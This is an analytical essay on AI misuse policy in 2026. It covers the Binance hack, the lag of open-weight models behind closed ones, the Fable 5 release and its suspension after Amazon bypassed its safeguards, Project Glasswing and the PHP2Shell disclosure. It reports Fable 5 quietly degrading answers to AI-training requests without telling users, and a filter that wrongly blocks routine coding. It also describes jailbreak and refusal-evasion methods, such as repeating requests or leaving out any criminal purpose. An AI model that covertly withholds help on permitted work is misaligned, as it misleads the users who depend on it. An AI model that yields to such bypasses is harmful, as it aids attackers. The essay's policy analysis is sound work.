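On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account of how it happened.

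The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) adds that the engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool and had clicked on a malicious advertisement. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the passwords. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who else was on the team.

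In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fake company took him through several rounds of interviews and then asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes and then moved on to others.

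It is hard to find a restriction on an AI provider that would have stopped this attack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's AI tool. Segal says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Segal has a commercial interest in the subject, since Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but the sequence of events supports him. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) notes that fake job interviews were already a well-known hacking technique.

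The attackers may have used AI in one other step. They won the second engineer's trust with a social media account full of personal photos and videos, which Landymore speculates AI might have made. If so, the provider of an image model could have refused the request, but the attackers could have copied a real person's photos instead.

An identity check would have approved Binance for the AI tool it used internally, because Binance is a real company with good reasons to use AI. Withholding the model from everyone would have removed the tool, but the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached his colleagues another way. If an outside provider ran the model, its filter might have blocked a request that plainly looked like an attack, or its monitoring might have raised an alarm in the nine days before the theft. Either would have required the provider to recognise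 an intruder in a legitimate customer's account. Binance was better placed to do that because it knew what its engineers normally did.

Hardening had more chances to stop the attack. Segal told The Jerusalem Post that running the coding test on a disposable virtual machine would have defeated it even if the engineer suspected nothing. He also blames a deployment permission that was too broad. Rescorla advises any company using an AI agent to assume that the model is as malicious as possible and to limit what it can reach. Such limits restrict an AI tool, but the company using it sets them, and they also protect its network from human intruders.

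Segal's cheapest suggestion, which requires no technology, is that employers promise in advance not to punish employees who report a job interview they suspect was fake. Employees otherwise have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the interview means admitting that they were looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no evidence that employees at Binance kept quiet for this reason.

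The theft is also evidence against relying on hardening. Binance had money and experience, and it said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats that year. In an earlier attack, hackers tried to bribe staff at several exchanges. Strict access rules and AI protected Binance and Kraken, while Coinbase lost data, according to DL News' *Binance and Kraken dodged Coinbase-style breaches using AI, employee access rules*. Yet one overlooked route was enough to allow the October theft. Smaller companies will find it harder to close every route.

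The theft is also a poor guide to how restrictions affect weaker attackers, because these hackers had the skill and patience for a five-month operation. Restrictions are more likely to stop people who couldn't manage one without AI. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) expects AI to make such thefts much worse soon. If AI lets ordinary criminals run fake interviews at hundreds of companies, restricting the models they use could prevent some of the attacks, although a virtual machine would still isolate the malware.

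Some of the damage was reversible. Constantin reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

### Who pays, and who is left exposed

Supporters of restrictions object that hardening makes everyone else pay for a risk that AI companies created. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They say that defences outside the model cost the rest of society a great deal, and that developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost because they profit from AI. In 2024 they saw no legal way to make developers pay, though an AI company could choose to fund a hospital's security.

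Kapoor and Narayanan also consider restrictions unfair because they burden companies that didn't commit the crime and members of the public who lose a useful tool. AI companies also didn't create all of the risk. A hospital with a five-year-old flaw in its server needed to patch it before chatbots were available. AI makes the delay more dangerous, which is a reason for developers to pay part of the cost, but not all of it.

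The smallest and poorest targets tend to be the last to improve. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems that are badly defended now. They propose that experts use AI to look for weaknesses in these systems, and that rewards for reporting flaws cover more than technology companies' products. Rescorla would give priority to critical services and to widely used open-source software that has no large company behind it. One example is OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A repair to such software can protect organisations that install it but could never have found the flaw themselves.

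These replies depend on governments spending the money. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that American policy on resilience has been underwhelming. Resilience requires funding from lawmakers and cooperation from many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a few companies without either. Until the help arrives, a restriction that keeps a capable model from an attacker may be the only new protection a small hospital gets.

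Making people harder to deceive is difficult, however much is spent on it. Rescorla expects no complete or easy solution to deepfake fraud, since criminals were already deceiving people without AI. Segal is just as doubtful about teaching engineers to spot fake interviews, because candidates in real coding interviews are also asked to download and run files. The best response is to use protections that work even when people are fooled. An engineer who believes the fake job is real can still run the test on a virtual machine. The father is less protected, because his bank can delay the payment but he may still insist on making it.

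Old industrial equipment poses a similar problem because some of it can't be patched, but its owners can still prepare for it to fail. Bernardi and colleagues recommend separate and redundant systems, so that one failure doesn't stop the whole service, and plans for restoring power quickly. In the thermostat attack that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, spare transformers would shorten the blackout even if nobody could fix the thermostats.

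Preparation takes time, though. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI may advance faster than institutions can respond, and some harm could be permanent by the time they do. The researchers therefore want adaptation alongside restrictions, and they ask AI companies to release their most advanced systems in stages so that others have time to prepare.

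## How well restrictions have held, and what they have cost

A staged release gives people time to prepare only while attackers can't get the same capability elsewhere. How long that lasts depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers give both the same tests, find the closed model that an open one equals, and count the months between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several of its estimates in *Open-weight models*. An earlier estimate, from 2024, appears in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Two government bodies have tested hacking in particular. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and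 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| AISI, for open models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
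| AISI, for two open models released in 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 | Common benchmarks | 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from a technically minded beginner's level to that of an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The second was a complete attack on a simulated company network. The main example had 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer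 of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a guarded network.

Based on these figures, about half a year is a reasonable estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, but it isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's figure for October is at the top of AISI's range and comes from different tests. The estimates also measure only past lags. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat them.

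### Distillation

One way to catch up faster is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This doesn't require stealing the stronger model's weights. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese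 models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, limiting who can use a closed model also slows the development of the open models that would otherwise replace it. Anthropic had this in mind when it released Fable 5 in June. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the model's filters screened for large-scale attempts to copy it, as well as for hacking and dangerous biology.

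The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is so far behind at writing exploits. This may be because a developer can copy only the answers that the original model's filters let through. If so, filters have an extra benefit, but this explanation is still a guess.

### The release and recall of Fable 5

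The most thoroughly reported test of a restriction began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 went to the public. When a filter detected a dangerous request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic had kept the earlier Mythos Preview from the public, but its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company now had more confidence in its safeguards.

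Before the launch, the American government, AISI, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks. It planned to detect these through monitoring, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate them.

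Ordinary users noticed the restrictions immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those on any other leading model. At first, when people asked for help training advanced AI models, Fable 5 gave them worse answers without telling them. After researchers objected angrily, Anthropic agreed to pass these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell users when it did so.

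Problems with the restriction emerged within two days. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told White House officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models in the United States or abroad.

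The administration had never ordered an AI company to restrict a model before it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) describes the legal basis as a licence requirement under a 2018 export law. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access at about 10 p.m.

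On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that this followed two weeks of intensive negotiations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

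### Whether the bypass was dangerous

The administration blames Anthropic for the order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official describing the controls as "a last resort". In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials describe the bypass in more alarming terms, saying it opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the government provided no details at first and that the company never refused to fix anything.

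Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work, it found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask.

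This is good evidence that the technique gave attackers little, although Anthropic ran the tests and chose to show Moussouris the report. The government also lifted the controls after a fix aimed at one technique, which would be odd if the bypass had exposed all of Mythos. But Anthropic had by then promised the government earlier access to future models, so the new filter may not have been the only reason it lifted the controls.

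Officials had some reason to worry even about a minor bypass, because Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards and a small failure can be an early sign of a larger one. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. The administration was considering what users might get from Fable 5 if its safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic was judging the model by what they had obtained so far.

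The White House may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports from an unnamed source that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Such a group might have attacked American systems with the model or distilled it. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had never raised this in their conversations about the bypass and the controls. If the suspicion was correct, the restrictions on who could use Mythos failed, and a better filter on Fable 5 wouldn't have fixed that.

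Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, concluded that the restriction against cyberattacks had failed within days. That conclusion fairly describes one filter on one kind of request. But it overstates the failure if it means that anyone could now use Fable 5 as they could have used Mythos, because Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak when it announced the model's return.

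### What defenders lost

The public went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and Anthropic's trusted partners went without Mythos 5 for two weeks. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that more than 100 security leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They wrote that defenders needed the best AI to repair decades of old code before attackers found the flaws. They also described Mythos-class models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good" (also quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). Many said they used other models for this work every day.

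The two claims are in tension. If other models can do the same work, attackers gain little from Fable 5, but defenders also lose little without it. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security company, called the letter contradictory and added that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Anthropic's other models remained available during the suspension. It was probably a modest setback for most defenders and a larger one for the partners who had been using Mythos 5 on critical systems. Nobody knows how many flaws went unrepaired because of it.

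Some of the drawbacks outlasted the suspension. Anthropic admits that the new filter wrongly blocks more requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, then, the filter made the product worse for honest programmers to block a technique that had revealed nothing attackers couldn't get from other models.

### Measuring what a restriction adds

A restriction prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't have done some other way. After the June dispute, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The first consideration is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools. If it adds nothing, the rating is 0. Otherwise, the rating also depends on how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it.

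Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model would behave identically, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that makes the June bypass look minor, but the reasoning is still sound.

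CAISI's tests give a rough idea of how much the closest restrictions were adding in the summer of 2026. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, together with the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of possible steps completed across 41 flaws. CAISI turned off the closed models' filters to measure what they could do:

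| Model | Who could use it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with filters | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | The public, with filters | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, with no way to recall it | 21% |

Attackers limited to open-weight models therefore lacked a great deal of capability, much more than those who could get past the filters on GPT-5.5. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already settled the question of restricting access. Judging by these scores, that was premature for the most difficult hacking, though one browser component is a narrow basis for judging attacks in general.

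### Who gives up and who switches

Some open-weight models refuse harmful requests, but testers have easily avoided those refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a criminal purpose, but refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose. The safety organisation SaferAI got no refusals on its own hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, sometimes refused, but AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times.

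Price is not an obstacle either. An attempt at AISI's long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The strongest open models need powerful data-centre chips, which a petty criminal is unlikely to own, but other companies host these models and sell access to them.

Scams need far less computing power. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) measured how much small open models would need to generate the text, images and audio required in past cases of voice-cloning fraud, spear phishing and disinformation. Consumer hardware was enough for nearly all of the cases. Ten second-hand chips, costing a few thousand dollars on eBay, would cover even the highest estimate.

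Puri also measured ordinary business uses, such as transcribing calls and recommending products, and each needed more computing power than any of the attacks. A limit on chips strict enough to stop the scammers would stop these business uses first. The main uncertainty is whether such small models write and speak well enough to fool people, which Puri considers likely but not fully proven.

These findings show that attackers can switch to open models, but not that they do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that criminals may turn to open models because extra computing power at the time of use can make a small model perform like a larger one. They give no cases of attackers doing so, and Puri simulated campaigns rather than following real criminals. The closest thing to evidence of switching is Bengio and colleagues' finding that open-weight models are implicated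 in many misuse incidents, but it doesn't show whether the people responsible had tried a closed model first.

Providers' own records suggest that open models are not yet as useful and convenient as restricted ones. The users Anthropic banned for cyber misuse would have had little reason to risk a ban if they were, though some may not have known about open models and others may have used both kinds. Providers can't track people after banning them, so we can't tell from their reports how many gave up.

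Friction probably stops more unskilled attackers than skilled ones, since an experienced hacker can set up an open model in an afternoon, but this difference may not last. Much of an AI model's hacking ability comes from the software around it, which breaks an attack into steps and connects the model to other tools. Goemans and colleagues note that once somebody works out how to build such software, the method spreads freely. A skilled attacker can then package an open model for people who couldn't have set it up themselves.

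Defenders can also switch to open models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, used some of them to fight off an attack on itself. As open models improve, restrictions on closed models therefore hinder defenders less, but also protect them less.

### Volume, delay and prevention

No published figure shows how many attacks have been stopped by restrictions. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes no attacks that used Fable or Mythos, which may mean that strict filters and limited access worked. But the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months the report covered, and monitoring can miss misuse. Even if the filters kept every criminal off Fable 5, they could still use the weaker models, which were good enough for the break-ins in the report.

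There is better evidence that restrictions delay attackers. Suppose a new capability would allow 100 extra break-ins a month, and open models match it after six months. A perfect restriction could prevent up to 600 break-ins, or 150 if three-quarters of the attackers could have succeeded with other tools. After six months it would prevent almost nothing, although the next closed model would start a new delay. If the lag stays constant, restrictions can keep attackers about six months behind the best models indefinitely, but attackers will still get each capability eventually.

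Restrictions probably no longer delay most written scams and voice clones, because small models that anyone can download are good enough or nearly so. Restricting the largest models can't prevent these frauds, though it may still inconvenience scammers who use a commercial service.

For hacking, too, some of the delay from restrictions has ended. Fable 5's filters block requests to turn a security patch into an exploit. On 29 October 2026, less than five months after Fable 5's release, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could do this for the Firefox browser. For six releases, the model turned published repairs into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Because Firefox's developers publish the code for a repair before the finished update reaches users, even users who installed every update immediately would have been exposed.

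## Restricting access for a time while defenders repair

A restriction that delays attackers by half a year can prevent harm even after it ends, if defenders spend that time fixing the flaws attackers would have used. Temporary restriction is a third position, alongside denying access permanently and hardening targets without restricting models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the clearest case for it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she thinks trying to keep the capability from attackers indefinitely is the wrong response.

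### The adaptation buffer

Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but matching an existing model's performance quickly gets cheaper. Toner's argument depends on both trends. Toner writes that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies that own enormous computing clusters. This doesn't work for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid, because more people can afford to develop it every year. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants and large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls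 would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner still sees a use for restrictions. She uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when a capability first appears in a closely held model and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could train the operators of power and water systems, improve security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of a capability. They can also test their models for dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

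Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to deny access indefinitely, but they also describe their programme as a way to gain time to make infrastructure more resilient. Toner has found that many other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. They still disagree about what a government should do when cheap models catch up with restricted ones. Toner would let the restriction lapse and rely on the preparations made in the meantime.

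She is not confident that this would work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she is pessimistic about society's chances. Even a single threat could leave defenders too little time, or infrastructure operators might find the necessary changes too hard. Somebody could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

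Restricting access can no longer give defenders much time to prepare for cloned-voice scams. The argument for temporary restrictions is more useful for software flaws, where attackers still lack some capabilities of the best closed models.

### Giving defenders access first

Withholding a model from everyone also stops defenders from using it, so an obvious improvement is to give defenders access first. Toner proposes that governments encourage companies to build the newest models' abilities into widely used security software before attackers get equivalent models.

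Some people go further and argue that defenders will always be safe if they have better models than attackers. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but not as a general solution. A better model protects a hospital only if somebody uses it on the hospital's systems and then makes repairs.

A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters. Suppose every system has a flaw at the start of the delay, and the number of unrepaired systems halves every 60 days:

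$$\text{share still exposed after } t \text{ days} = 2^{-t/60}$$

About 35% of systems would remain exposed after three months, 12.5% after six and 1.6% after twelve. If attackers gained the capability after six months, only one system in eight would still be open to them. But the 60-day figure is invented, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that repairs are much slower.

### Project Glasswing

The first large trial of defender-first access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave access to organisations that build or maintain important software. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that these included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and that Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits.

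Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls.

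Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. Outsiders can't count them either, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without announcing who found each flaw. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, offers better evidence. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself, and by 22 May it had these results for serious flaws:

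| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked to receive findings immediately.

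Most of the work came after the model had found a flaw. A reviewer had to reproduce it, reassess how serious it was, check whether a fix already existed and write a report. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then had to design and release a repair. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up, and they were also receiving many poor AI-written reports from other people. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes flaws still unpatched, which were the great majority.

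Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer at another organisation to do the work. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't report how serious or difficult those flaws were, but it suggests that access to the strongest model was not the main constraint on repairing open-source software.

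### Schneier's criticism and the later figures

In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. After the May update, he objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

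The complaint about patches was accurate but premature. Software companies conventionally give a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and many of the reports were less than 90 days old. Anthropic also had good reason to withhold details, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It has partly answered the demand for evidence by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the record.

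It is harder to tell whether Mythos was better at finding flaws. In government tests, it did better than other models at building exploits, which is a different skill. Mozilla's results compare it only with an older Anthropic model, and the two were tested on different versions of Firefox.

By autumn, the 90-day explanation applied to fewer of the flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) has since published totals for November:

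| Flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws still tripled, because Anthropic was reporting flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers were releasing patches. Anthropic also has a backlog of flaws it has not yet reported, which it attributes to the time human review takes.

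These totals give a rough estimate to replace the invented 60 days. Maintainers released 532 patches between the two dates. Even if all of them fixed flaws from the May backlog, 967 of the original 1,499 would remain after 164 days. At that rate, the backlog halves about every 260 days. Some reports were wrong or described flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, which makes repairs look slower than they were. But even if a fifth of the backlog needed no repair, the rest would still take more than 190 days to halve. These estimates cover only how quickly maintainers write patches, not how quickly users install them.

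In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, reported a much lower count of 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also include patches that maintainers released without answering Anthropic's report. The larger figure is therefore the better measure of repair.

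VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the flaws weren't very dangerous. That doesn't follow, because attackers would also have exploited few of them if the project had succeeded and maintainers had patched the flaws before attackers discovered them.

VulnCheck's evidence about wasted effort is stronger. Exaggerated reports take up time that maintainers could have spent on dangerous flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. Cornelißen adds that Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, or about 17% of the total. One analysis found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while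 maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Delay at this stage also carries the risk that attackers will find the flaws themselves. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted two findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates. By November there were more than 1,600. Some may reflect better record-keeping, but others are probably flaws that somebody else found while Anthropic's report was waiting. If other defenders can find them, attackers may be able to as well.

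Anthropic and other companies have begun to pay for more of the repair work. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, describes a separate programme at Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM. However, Anthropic's fund consists of AI usage credits, and the maintainers who asked for fewer reports mainly lacked time.

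### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, defenders had to quickly repair two flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the underlying memory problem in 2024, while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so the work stalled repeatedly.

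AI-assisted research ended the delay. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began examining PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The Foundation had already had PHP scanned with Mythos, but it credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz with revealing how serious the problem was. Access to several companies' models and researchers therefore helped.

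The repair took 71 days from those first reports, even though the Foundation made it the top priority and staff eventually worked through weekends. More than a third of a six-month buffer would have passed before the public could install the patch. Part of the 71 days went to secretly giving the patch to large web hosts and software distributors, so that they could protect many sites at once. Everyone involved agreed to an embargo, a promise to reveal nothing before 22 October.

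Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts on 17 October, and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) says Amazon discovered an early attempt. The attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently.

On 20 October, information about the flaws began to leak when their identification numbers circulated online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. That night, about 16 hours before the patch, a decoy server run by the security company OffSeq received its first request resembling the attack (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

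Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard released the fix to its own customers without waiting for the others. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up. Amazon's finding gives Lorenc some support, but the early release protected only Chainguard's customers. Attackers could study the fix to find the flaws while everyone else waited for it.

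The Foundation published the patches later that day, one day ahead of schedule. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. According to InfoQ, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and how to update it. Attack attempts increased soon after the release, but Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the feared wave of mass break-ins hadn't happened by 30 October.

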